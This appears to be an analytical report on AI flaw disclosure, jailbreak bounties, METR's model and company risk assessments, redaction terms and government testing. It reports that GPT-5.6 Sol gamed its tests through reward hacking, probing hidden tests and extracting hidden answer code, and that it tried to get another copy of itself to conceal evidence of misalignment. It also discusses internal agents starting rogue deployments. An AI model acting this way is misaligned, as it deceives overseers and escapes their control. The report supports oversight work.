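Some secrecy makes sense, because the details of a successful submission could help an attacker. A jailbreak that one developer has fixed may still work on another company's model, but that is also a reason to let the finder warn that company, which these NDAs don't clearly allow. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that NDAs keep full prompts and harmful outputs secret, but let researchers describe their work in general terms once the flaw is fixed or a set period has passed. They would also let researchers notify governments and other affected developers. Their proposal would protect the dangerous details about as well as the present terms do, but the developer would lose control over whether the public learns that someone beat its safeguards.

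### Coordinated disclosure and safe harbour

Software companies have dealt with a similar problem for decades through coordinated disclosure. Whoever finds a flaw reports it privately to the company, allows time for a fix, often a few months, and then publishes the flaw. If it affects several companies, a coordinator can warn them all and agree on a date with them. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University has done this since 1988.

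Anthropic follows much of this practice for flaws in its own infrastructure and code. Under the May 2026 rules of its public bug bounty, a report must include steps to reproduce the flaw and a working demonstration. Anthropic promises to acknowledge a report within three business days, and decides at its "sole discretion" whether the flaw is real. Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish, but they must wait for its written confirmation, which has no deadline. Researchers may report similar flaws in other companies' services. An earlier policy, which Anthropic (2026) has since replaced, encouraged them to send a separate report to every company affected.

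Under the rules' safe harbour, Anthropic will not take legal action against researchers who, in its judgement, acted in good faith and followed the guidelines. Researchers must do no more than they need to prove the flaw, keep no data they come across, and make no threats. The safe harbour does not mention account bans, which could also end a researcher's work on a model.

Jailbreaks are outside the scope of this bounty. Anthropic asks people to report them by email instead, with enough detail to reproduce the problem. A researcher who jailbreaks Claude on her own initiative and reports it responsibly therefore can't be sure that the safe harbour protects her.

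Anthropic made an exception for cybersecurity in the summer of 2026. Fortune reported that the US government had effectively kept Anthropic's Fable model off the market for most of June over security concerns. After the model returned, Anthropic opened a channel for reports of jailbreaks that unlock Fable 5's hacking abilities. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, anyone can use the channel without an NDA, publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and report the same jailbreak to other developers. Anthropic doesn't pay for these reports. The channel covers a released model, but it shows that a developer can accept jailbreak reports without requiring testers to keep them confidential indefinitely.

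Barton-Cooper and Gleave think outside pressure explains why Anthropic is open about cyber jailbreaks and secretive about those involving biological and other weapons. A better explanation may be that people can fix a software flaw once they know about it, but have no similar fix for a published pathogen recipe. Anthropic endorses the common view among security experts that disclosing software flaws helps defenders more than attackers. The lack of a fix for pathogens justifies keeping the prompts and answers secret, but it is a weaker argument for hiding the fact that a jailbreak existed.

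Anthropic has also published a draft scale for grading cyber jailbreaks, which partly answers the complaint about hidden marking schemes. The scale adds up scores for how far a jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily they could turn it into an attack, and how easily they could find it. The total gives a level from 0 to 4, which Anthropic may raise but not lower. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools is level 0, whatever its other scores.

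The last of the four scores, ease of discovery, is zero for a jailbreak that a trusted reporter keeps confidential and the maximum for the same jailbreak posted online. This is reasonable as a measure of risk, but it would penalise the more careful researcher if rewards were based on it.

### A standard report for AI flaws

Many jailbreaks affect several companies' models, but each company has its own reporting form and rules. In 2025, more than 30 researchers proposed a common system, which MIT Media Lab's *Researchers Propose a Better Way to Report Dangerous AI Flaws* describes. Shayne Longpre, the lead author and a PhD student at MIT, said that people at the time either emailed flaws to the developer and never heard of them again, or posted them on social media to shame the developer.

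Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) describes the proposal's three parts. Researchers would file a standard report and follow good-faith rules, such as doing no harm to users and protecting their privacy. Companies would promise not to sue or ban researchers who did so. A "Disclosure Coordination Center" would pass reports to every affected developer and keep a public record of known flaws and what developers had done about them.

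A working version of the report followed a year later. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, compared 12 existing reporting systems, consulted 49 experts, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and built an online form. It begins by asking whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it on purpose, and whether it involves sexual abuse material showing children. If the last answer is yes, the form stops and directs the person to the proper authorities, because even holding the evidence may be a crime. The main fields are these:

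| Field | What the reporter enters | Required? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reporter | An identifier; contact details are optional | Yes |
| System | The model or product, ideally with its version | Yes |
| Type of flaw | Actual or possible harm, with or without a malicious user | Yes |
| Description | What the system did | Yes |
| Impact | The kinds of harm, chosen from a list | Yes |
| Time | Date and time | Yes |
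| Session | An identifier that lets the developer find its own logs | No |
| Reproduction | Steps to repeat the flaw, and statistics on the result | No |
| Evidence | Files, each with a description | No |
| People and place | Who is affected, and where | No |
| Policy | Any rule the behaviour may break | No |
| Disclosure | Whether the flaw is public, or soon will be | No |

Much of this reflects what developers asked for. They told the researchers that they need more than a model's name to act on a report, because the same model may behave differently in another version, mode, or company's product. Some wanted to know the reporter's country, because developers' legal duties depend on it. Security researchers wanted a short form because they expected a long one to discourage people from reporting. The form therefore requires only six fields and shows the others when they are relevant. Existing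 forms ranged from seven fields, for OpenAI's security bounty, to 53.

Two of the optional fields, how often the flaw occurs and whether its finder plans to make it public, would be especially useful to a company deciding what to fix first. A flaw that appears once in a thousand tries may need a different response from one that appears every time. Disclosure plans matter because a flaw that will be public tomorrow is more urgent than one its finder will keep quiet about, yet of the systems in the survey, only Google's and the CERT Coordination Center's included a field for them.

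The form is meant for released systems, but a pre-release tester could also use it. Reporters can fill it in, download the result and send it themselves, and Longpre and colleagues do not store a copy. A red teamer could therefore give the developer a well-organised report on a checkpoint without breaking an NDA. Sending the report to other companies through the same system would probably break the NDA, since even the checkpoint's name is likely to be confidential.

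### Adoption by late 2026, and developers' reasons for caution

No large developer appears to have adopted the whole proposal. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre launched the form on 1 July as a demonstration that could deliver reports to only a few organisations, which they did not name (*AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, 2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all advised on the design, but that doesn't commit them to accepting the reports.

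Companies have gone further with coordinated disclosure, mostly for conventional security flaws. According to Longpre and colleagues, the security programmes of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all offer a path to public disclosure. Google's programme also accepts reports of three of the four kinds of prompt attack it defines, and sends complaints about harmful content elsewhere. For jailbreaks, Anthropic's channel for Fable 5 comes closest to the proposal. Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their security programmes, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave.

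Piao, Li and Woods studied AI vendors' disclosure policies in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) and found that most of the vendors, 115 companies, had not updated their policies to cover AI flaws. They included large firms such as Huawei, Intel and Samsung. A company that hasn't updated its policy may still fix AI flaws. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, was in this group but had fixed at least one.

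Developers have given several reasons for caution. Google argues that a disclosure programme is the wrong tool for jailbreaks because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree because some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks based on a few examples. Both could be right about different jailbreaks. At the workshop that Stanford HAI covered in 2024, Lama Ahmad of OpenAI said that companies lacked a clear way to tell which outside evaluators to trust, and on what subjects. Promising not to ban anyone who claims to be a researcher would be risky, because a malicious user's prompts may look just like a tester's.

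The volume of reports is another concern. Anthropic's bounty rules let it close false or theoretical reports that come from automated scanners or AI. Security researchers warned the designers of FLARE-AI that near-identical reports could flood a shared system. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that a central collection of unfixed flaws would also attract attackers, which is one reason not to store reports.

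Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that developers also have a motive they have not stated. A company may prefer not to reply to a warning because a record of it could later help someone suing the company show negligence. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, with evidence of very dangerous answers, and received only an automated response. xAI may have feared a lawsuit, or nobody may have been reading the inbox.

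## METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol, published under OpenAI's right of approval

Testing organisations can often publish more than bounty participants can, though OpenAI may first have to approve what they write. On 26 June 2026, METR published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's new flagship model, subject to OpenAI's approval. Parts of the evaluation were unflattering, including the finding that the model had cheated so often on METR's tasks that METR no longer trusted its main measurement.

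METR relies mainly on donations rather than payment from developers, and it refuses donations made or directed by employees of the leading AI companies. In August 2026, it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. METR can also test some models without a developer's help. Its *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports since 2023, of which 12 came from partnerships with developers. The other three covered Chinese models and did not involve their developers. But METR runs these independent tests only after release, too late to influence the launch.

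### What OpenAI supplied

OpenAI gave METR the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version, which presumably lacked some of the usual safeguards. METR could also read the model's raw reasoning. OpenAI supplied a guide for outside assessors on setting up Codex and updated its answers to a questionnaire from an earlier METR risk assessment. It also shared the model's scores on other benchmarks and described incidents in which the model had misbehaved.

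### How cheating changed the result

METR's main measure, the 50% time horizon, is the length of task, in hours of human work, at which a model succeeds half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon completes about half the tasks that take people two hours. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* points out that this does not mean the model can run for two hours.

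To estimate the horizon, METR gives the model a large set of software tasks, most of which human contractors have completed while being timed. It then fits a curve to the model's success rate at each task length. The result depends heavily on the longest tasks, because those show where the model starts to fail.

GPT-5.6 Sol often engaged in reward hacking, which METR calls cheating. In one task, the model put exploits in its interim submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests that would score it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same basic agent software, but it did not publish the rate. It cautioned that its prompts and task instructions could also affect how often a model cheats.

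METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

None of these is clearly right. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure may understate the model's ability, because it might have been able to do the task without cheating. Counting it as a success gives the model credit for work it did not do. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval stretches to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work. The highest estimate is well beyond the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable, and METR did not regard any of the three estimates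 as a robust measurement.

Cheating had mattered much less seven months earlier, when METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. An automated monitor flagged 27 of 385 runs, and human reviewers confirmed cheating in 14, about 4% of all runs. Counting those 14 as successes would have raised the estimate from about 2 hours 45 minutes to 3 hours 48 minutes, not enough to change METR's conclusions. The problem is unlikely to go away. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

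In November 2025, METR projected that the horizon of OpenAI's models would probably stay below 20 hours for the next six months, which it considered too short for the catastrophic risks it was studying. For GPT-5.6 Sol, even the standard method gave an interval reaching 40 hours. Because the measurement was unreliable, METR instead based its judgement of risk on the long-term trend and on benchmark scores that OpenAI had given it. It still concluded that the model's abilities in software and research were not far beyond those of other leading models, and that the model could not fully automate AI research.

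METR also judged that the model did not reach "Critical", the top level for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published on 9 July, placed the model below "High", the next level down. METR's published conclusion does not cover that stronger claim.

OpenAI told METR about incidents of misbehaviour, including attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR was reassured that OpenAI had caught and disclosed such fairly obvious behaviour, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. This inference seems weak, since a monitor that catches clumsy concealment may still miss more skilful concealment. METR partly acknowledged this, saying that it might become more concerned if future models misbehaved much less often, because they might have learned to hide their misbehaviour.

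### Reading the note on independence

METR began the post with a "note on independence" almost the same as its note on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR had worked under a standard NDA, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams again had to approve the text. As before, there was an informal understanding that they would check only for confidential material.

OpenAI's legal right to block conclusions based on non-public information probably covered more of the report this time. METR published its post on 26 June, but GPT-5.6 Sol did not reach the general public until 9 July, so the exception for information that had since become public helped METR less. When it published, nearly everything METR knew about the model, including the benchmark scores behind its main conclusion, came from non-public access or from OpenAI itself. If OpenAI's lawyers had objected to that conclusion, METR would have had only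 an informal understanding to rely on against OpenAI's legal right.

METR said it had made no changes to its "conclusions, takeaways or tone" because of the review, nor any others that it considered problematic. It could still have made cuts that it thought reasonable. OpenAI's review of the GPT-5 report had led to such cuts, which Sato listed in a comment on an online forum. METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol has no list of cuts, so readers can't tell whether there were any.

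Still, the post's publication is some evidence that OpenAI kept to the understanding. To protect the company's image, its communications staff could have objected to the account of the cheating or to METR's remark that the model concealed misbehaviour, but they approved both.

However, OpenAI may have had little reason to object. It acknowledged in its own system card that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what users intended in coding tasks, though it said this was still rare. METR also reached a favourable overall conclusion and praised several of OpenAI's safety practices. OpenAI's approval of this post doesn't show how it would respond to a much harder test, such as a report that used confidential evidence to argue against releasing a model.

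### Whether the terms depend on the developer

The terms have differed between OpenAI and Anthropic, but they have also changed over time and from one project to another.

METR included the same note in its GPT-5 report of August 2025 and added that no other report on its website had needed such approval. It had already published evaluations of OpenAI's GPT-4.5, o3 and o4-mini, so the requirement was new even for OpenAI. METR attributed the requirement to the sensitive information it had received, so it had in effect accepted OpenAI's approval in return for better evidence. For GPT-5, OpenAI had answered a new "assurance checklist", and METR's *Progress Report* (2025) credits the answers with increasing METR's confidence that its results were not misleading.

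Anthropic's terms varied within a few months of 2026. Besides testing new models, METR assessed one part of Anthropic's account of its own risks in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used much more internal information to estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

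| METR publication | Developer's power over the text | What METR disclosed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | OpenAI had to approve it | Cuts did not affect conclusions or tone |
| Claude Mythos 5, June 2026 | Not stated | No note on independence |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | OpenAI had to approve it | No change to conclusions, takeaways or tone |
| Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | Anthropic could review and edit it | METR drafted the text and signed off the final version |
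| Misalignment review, October 2026 | Anthropic could veto or redact it | No redactions; minor changes after feedback |
| Research acceleration, November 2026 | Anthropic could redact non-public information | Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative |

According to the notes on GPT-5 and Claude Opus 5.5, OpenAI had to approve a report that METR published as its own, whereas Anthropic could edit a summary that METR had drafted for Anthropic's system card. Anthropic needed METR's sign-off, so it could not attribute to METR a text that METR rejected. But the sign-off alone would not have entitled METR to publish a version that Anthropic rejected, so in a serious disagreement METR might have been no better off than with OpenAI.

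Putting the summary in a system card also lets the developer frame it. Anthropic determined in the executive summary of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 that the model was far from replacing its researchers and had not produced a sustained doubling in the pace of development. It added that findings from external testing were consistent with this. But METR had explained in its summary that its work was not meant to verify whether the model met any specific threshold in Anthropic's policies. Both statements can be true, but someone who read only the executive summary might think that outside testers had endorsed more than METR had.

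The terms changed later, after Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. The company announced this access in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October. It argued that it could not publish all the relevant information, because some would help malicious actors and some was commercially sensitive, so evaluators should examine it and publish their evidence and conclusions. Jurkovic and colleagues, who had started their review before the announcement, had worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report, under a veto, and expected different terms in future.

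Under the terms for the November assessment, METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether its findings depended significantly on the redacted material. It disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the best evidence, and included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Anthropic said it meant to remove confidential information that could help other developers advance faster. Readers therefore had to take much of the argument on trust, but they knew where evidence was missing. METR said it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk.

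One of METR's conclusions from this work was awkward for Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Because this finding concerns the company's own safety rules, its publication is probably better evidence of METR's freedom than a report of cheating on a benchmark. Both this review and METR's earlier risk assessment of four companies, which METR published without their approval, suggest that a developer can share a lot of confidential information without needing a veto.

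Better publication terms would not satisfy every critic. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. The ties don't show that METR softened any finding, and METR deserves credit for disclosing them. But the point about authority also applies to OpenAI, which can withdraw METR's access.

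### How METR keeps secrets

METR must also prevent accidental leaks, especially when it works for several competing developers. Under the confidentiality policy it described in February 2026, METR labels documents and Slack channels with one of the six levels of sensitivity, so staff don't have to remember how secret something is. They can't share a document outside METR unless someone has explicitly marked it for sharing.

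For each evaluation, METR makes a secret copy of its testing and analysis code that only the people working on that evaluation can open. Only they can generate or see the model's answers, so someone who joins METR to study one company's model doesn't automatically get to read transcripts from another's. Colleagues refer to a model by a codename, such as "playful-panda", and to its developer as the "playful-panda lab", even when they both know which model it is.

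New staff practise handling sensitive questions in live mock interviews. The policy also warns about more ordinary slips, such as naming a secret project in a calendar entry that appears on a meeting-room display. METR keeps a log of slips and near-misses and reviews what went wrong. Its systems also pose risks. For example, the attackers who probed them in May 2026 tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by accident (METR, 2026).

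Staff who comment on AI companies must use only public information and make clear that they are doing so. They may say that a company's safety policy lacks something METR recommends, or that METR found one company's model better than another's at general autonomous tasks. Outside official communications, they should avoid saying that no company has a model that is close to being able to do a particular task. Because staff may have seen unreleased models, such a statement could reveal what those models can't do.

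The rule also limits how METR's staff can correct a developer in public. If a company exaggerated its model's safety, a researcher who knew this from a confidential test could dispute the claim only with evidence that was already public.

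## METR's four-company risk assessment, published without company approval

Early in 2026, before METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI joined Anthropic, Google and Meta in a pilot risk assessment that gave it less control than the Sol test did. The assessment ended in a public report that none of the four companies had a right to approve. They could only decide which of their non-public facts METR included.

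METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers the AI agents that companies use internally. METR assessed whether these agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission, and how well such a deployment could withstand security and monitoring. Because METR was assessing companies rather than a model about to be released, it had no launch date to meet and could repeat the assessment periodically.

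### From private reports to a public one

The assessment covered 16 February to 16 March 2026. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning. The companies also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast the technology was progressing. They probably provided some of this by answering a questionnaire, since OpenAI later updated its questionnaire answers for the GPT-5.6 Sol test.

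| Stage | What METR did | What a company could do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Access | Tested the models and collected information | Leave without the public finding out |
| Private report | Reported its findings to each company separately | Leave without the public finding out |
| Approval of facts | Asked which non-public facts it could publish | Redact or anonymise them; leave silently until it approved the first one |
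| Courtesy draft | Sent all four a draft a week before the planned publication date | Comment |
| Publication | Published the report | Nothing |

METR told the companies that it was sending the draft as notice, not for approval. It made minor edits that week to correct details or add information.

Suppose one company's monitoring system checks only half of what its agents do. METR includes this figure in its private report, but the company refuses to make it public. METR can still publish its conclusion that agents had an opportunity to do harm, but it has to support that conclusion with other evidence or ask readers to trust its judgment. Under the terms for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI could have blocked a conclusion like this too.

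METR's main conclusion was that the companies' agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not to make them highly robust. It expected such deployments to become substantially more robust in the coming months. A company with a veto might well have objected to these findings. But the conclusion was about internal agents in general, so it didn't embarrass any particular company.

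### How METR's concessions could bias the report

In a footnote, METR listed several concessions and said that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability".

The first was silent exit, which meant a company could leave without the public learning it had taken part. If a fifth company had joined, read an alarming private report about itself and left, the public would have seen only a report on the other four. Readers who took those four to represent the industry would have been too reassured, even if everything METR wrote about them was true. There is no evidence that this happened, but the arrangement would hide it if it had. Silent exit also gave companies some leverage while METR was still asking for permission to use their information, because a company that disliked the requests could leave without harming its reputation.

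METR acknowledged that companies' redactions had removed "a number of interesting pieces of color" that supported its key claims. It noted redactions only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it called a subjective judgement. In the report's summary statement, METR therefore assures readers only that, except where noted, nothing important to its conclusions is missing. Since the lost details supported claims that agents might do harm, their absence probably makes those claims look weaker than they did to METR. A reader with a different question, such as whether one company monitors its agents less than the others, can't tell whether the answer was cut.

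METR also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its core assessment. A careful editor might do the same, but METR did not say that it held flattering claims to the same standard. If it didn't, the report would slightly favor the companies. For similar reasons, METR tried not to invite obvious comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety. This probably made it easier for competitors to take part together, but it also withheld information that customers and regulators would want and spared the weakest company pressure to catch up.

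METR said its work depends on strong working relationships with companies, which influenced both its offer of silent exit and its fairly high bar for contesting redactions. Nobody had run such a process before, and companies were presumably more willing to start if they could stop quietly. METR stood by its conclusions and said the pilot gave it more access and editorial independence than earlier outside evaluations had. It also wanted future assessments to have clearer standards for what companies must disclose to the assessor and the public.

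The concessions seem reasonable for a first attempt, though all of them favour the companies. A commenter on METR's post argued that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. That may be changing, because a company that has publicly pledged to work with outside evaluators has more to lose by leaving. Anthropic wrote in October that it had signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

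### What a reviewer of redacted reports can tell the public

METR has also reviewed risk reports that Anthropic wrote about itself, publishing five reviews between October 2025 and November 2026. Anthropic can cut material from both its own reports and METR's reviews of them.

| Review | Subject | Anthropic's power over METR's text | What happened to METR's text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2025 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Publication review, with an informal understanding that it was for leaks | No changes |
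| March 2026 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Redaction and a general veto | METR reworded one minor point |
| May 2026 | Automated research, February report | Redaction and a general veto | No redactions |
| October 2026 | Misalignment, August report | Redaction and a general veto | No redactions; minor changes after feedback |
| November 2026 | Automated research, August report | Redaction of non-public information | METR described every redaction important to its conclusions |

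For the first review, Anthropic gave METR both the full report and the version with cuts, and asked it to comment publicly on the cuts. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covers what kind of material Anthropic removed, whether its stated reasons were right, whether the cuts fairly balanced the company's interests and the public's, and whether any cut was relevant to METR's own assessment of the report's claims. A reviewer can answer these questions without revealing what the missing passages contain.

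METR found two material redactions. One removed an estimate of how much the effective computing power used to train Opus 4 exceeded that used for an earlier model. The other removed information about the differences between Opus 4 and Opus 4.1. METR thought Anthropic was right to withhold both but recommended that it summarise them, and the final report stated that Anthropic had shared this information with METR. METR's view that the risk was also low for Opus 4.1 relied on redacted information, so readers knew they had to take that conclusion on trust. They had to trust Anthropic as well as METR, because METR could not directly verify the computing estimates.

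METR also confirmed that Anthropic had marked each cut where it occurred, so readers could trust that an unmarked paragraph was complete.

Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6 had five redactions. METR wrote in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) that "the redacted information did not have a large influence on METR's conclusions". Anthropic had labelled four of the redactions as protecting intellectual property, but METR pointed out that one of the four contained none, although it was commercially sensitive. METR thought that publishing any of the five passages would disadvantage Anthropic without telling the public much more about the risk, but that Anthropic could release part of one with little disadvantage.

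### What redaction statements miss

A statement about redactions covers only what a company wrote down and then removed. Anthropic told METR several things in private correspondence that never appeared in the Opus 4.6 report, and METR did not review whether it was right to leave them out. METR's review made some of them public. For example, Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 was much better than earlier models at completing suspicious side tasks unnoticed, but it told METR privately that these experiments had methodological problems and that the model probably performed worse than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about this ability and slightly more worried that other experiments in the report contained undetected errors.

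Anthropic's February 2026 report on automated research had no specific redactions for METR to comment on, but it relied heavily on evidence the public could not see. The main evidence was a survey asking 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Anthropic wrote that none believed the model met the threshold. Five had answered otherwise before Anthropic followed up with them.

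Anthropic told METR in correspondence that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) called the published claim inaccurate, since only 15 employees had put the chance below 50%. The survey's lowest option was also "<50%", so the response of someone who thought the chance was 40% would have counted as evidence of low risk.

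METR judged the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate. It agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests and months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of these findings but allowed it. This is fairly good evidence of restraint, because METR had used confidential information to show that a public claim was wrong. It doesn't show what Anthropic would do if METR concluded that the risk was high.

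Private feedback can also improve a report before it is published. During the first review, Anthropic told METR that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to hide its motives. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

The drawback is that readers may never learn what was wrong with the draft. An earlier version of METR's 2025 review raised 6 significant and 17 minor issues, while the published version raised 3 and 9. METR kept a better record from the next review on. METR (2026) published one review of the original Opus 4.6 report it received and another of the revised report, and recommended that readers use the first review. The second dropped 2 significant and 6 minor issues, which METR listed. METR (2026) did the same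 for the February report, so Anthropic could correct the survey claim and readers could still see that it had made it.

Differences in wording between a private report and a public one can matter as much as marked redactions. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but wrote that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public sentence was defensible, but it would have left readers more confident than Anthropic was that the figure was below two, and only someone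 who had read both versions could point this out.

### A second exercise, with one company

METR had tentatively planned to repeat the four-company process in late 2026 but appears not to have published a second such report by early December. It lists a second risk assessment exercise from August to October 2026, and the dates match those of an assessment that covered only Anthropic and examined how much AI was speeding up research there.

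That assessment was much deeper. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR put the equivalent of 2.5 full-time staff on it for eleven weeks and conducted about 15 interviews. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out that METR still lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and was 1.4 times when METR included other developers' models.

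METR noted that some of Anthropic's cuts to this assessment were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect. Much of the missing evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together. This is a harder case than the computing estimate in the 2025 review. Readers lose little by accepting a reviewer's summary of a missing figure that has one clear meaning, but they lose the chance to reach a different view when experts who have seen the evidence can't agree on what it means.

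### METR's proposal and its terms for working with companies

METR now proposes that developers work with it to produce and share evidence on three subjects, none of which depends on an upcoming model launch. The first is what can be learned about a developer's models from its internal incidents, and whether training may be hiding signs of worse misbehaviour. The second is whether internal agents could cause serious harm without anyone catching them, and the third is how much automation is speeding up the growth of AI capabilities. METR presents this as a way to inform the public about the risk of losing control of AI.

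The redaction terms for the November assessment came from the transparency approach METR set out in October 2026. They go further than those of the spring pilot, in which METR flagged only the redactions it thought highly relevant. They also meet METR's March aim of limiting publication review to redactions and dropping the general veto.

METR's conflict-of-interest policy commits it to reduce conflicts where it can and disclose the rest in its assessments. Anthropic argues that evaluators should not depend financially or operationally on the company they evaluate. METR may not fully meet that standard, because it uses what it calls "significant free tokens" from AI companies for its own research and engineering as well as evaluations.

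Ajeya Cotra, a member of METR's technical staff writing in a personal capacity, questions how much weight outside judgements should carry. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she argues that it is too early to speak of "verifying" or "auditing" safety, because companies don't make structured claims that anyone could cleanly check and researchers have no settled methods for measuring the risk. She also argues that safety standards can't develop if everyone has to rely on opaque judgement. A redaction statement helps readers decide how far to trust METR's judgement, but it doesn't let other researchers test that judgement against the evidence.

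Anthropic's objection that some evidence would help attackers or competitors is a good reason to withhold particular facts, but it doesn't justify every redaction. METR mostly supported Anthropic's redactions, but said the company could have published part of one passage in the Opus 4.6 report with little downside. This suggests that Anthropic removed slightly more than it needed to.

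## Government testers in the United Kingdom and the United States

Governments receive some of the evidence that developers least want to publish, such as how well a model attacks computer networks. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) do much of the testing that produces this evidence. Neither is a regulator, so a developer can refuse to give them a model, as Anthropic reportedly did when AISI wanted to test Claude Mythos 5.1.

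The British government set up AISI in 2023 to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. By the end of 2025, AISI had studied more than 30 leading systems. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Commerce Department, and grew out of a 2023 executive order by President Biden. Both bodies were originally called "AI Safety Institutes." CAISI was expected to shift from safety to speeding up AI under President Trump, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, but it kept testing models and had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models.

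### Agreements with developers since 2024

Most of the agreements are voluntary memoranda of understanding (MOUs), which set out what each side intends to do and usually can't be enforced in court.

| Date | Parties | What they announced |
| --- | --- | --- |
| April 2024 | The British and American institutes | Joint tests, shared research and model access, exchanges of experts |
| August 2024 | The US institute with Anthropic and OpenAI | Research and testing agreements |
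| December 2025 | AISI with Google DeepMind | A new research MOU |
| By May 2026 | CAISI with Anthropic and OpenAI | Updated MOUs |
| 5 May 2026 | CAISI with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI | Tests before and after release, and research |
| 5 May 2026 | AISI with Microsoft | Work on dangerous capabilities, safeguards and society's resilience |

MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that CAISI renegotiated the 2024 agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, including its AI action plan and directives from the commerce secretary. The secretary made CAISI the industry's main government contact for testing.

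The fullest public description of the American terms is a short press release, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. CAISI may test models before and after public release, including in classified settings. Developers often supply versions with some or all of the safeguards removed. Staff from other parts of government may take part. The agreements have "the flexibility required to rapidly respond" to advances in AI, which could mean that much is settled case by case.

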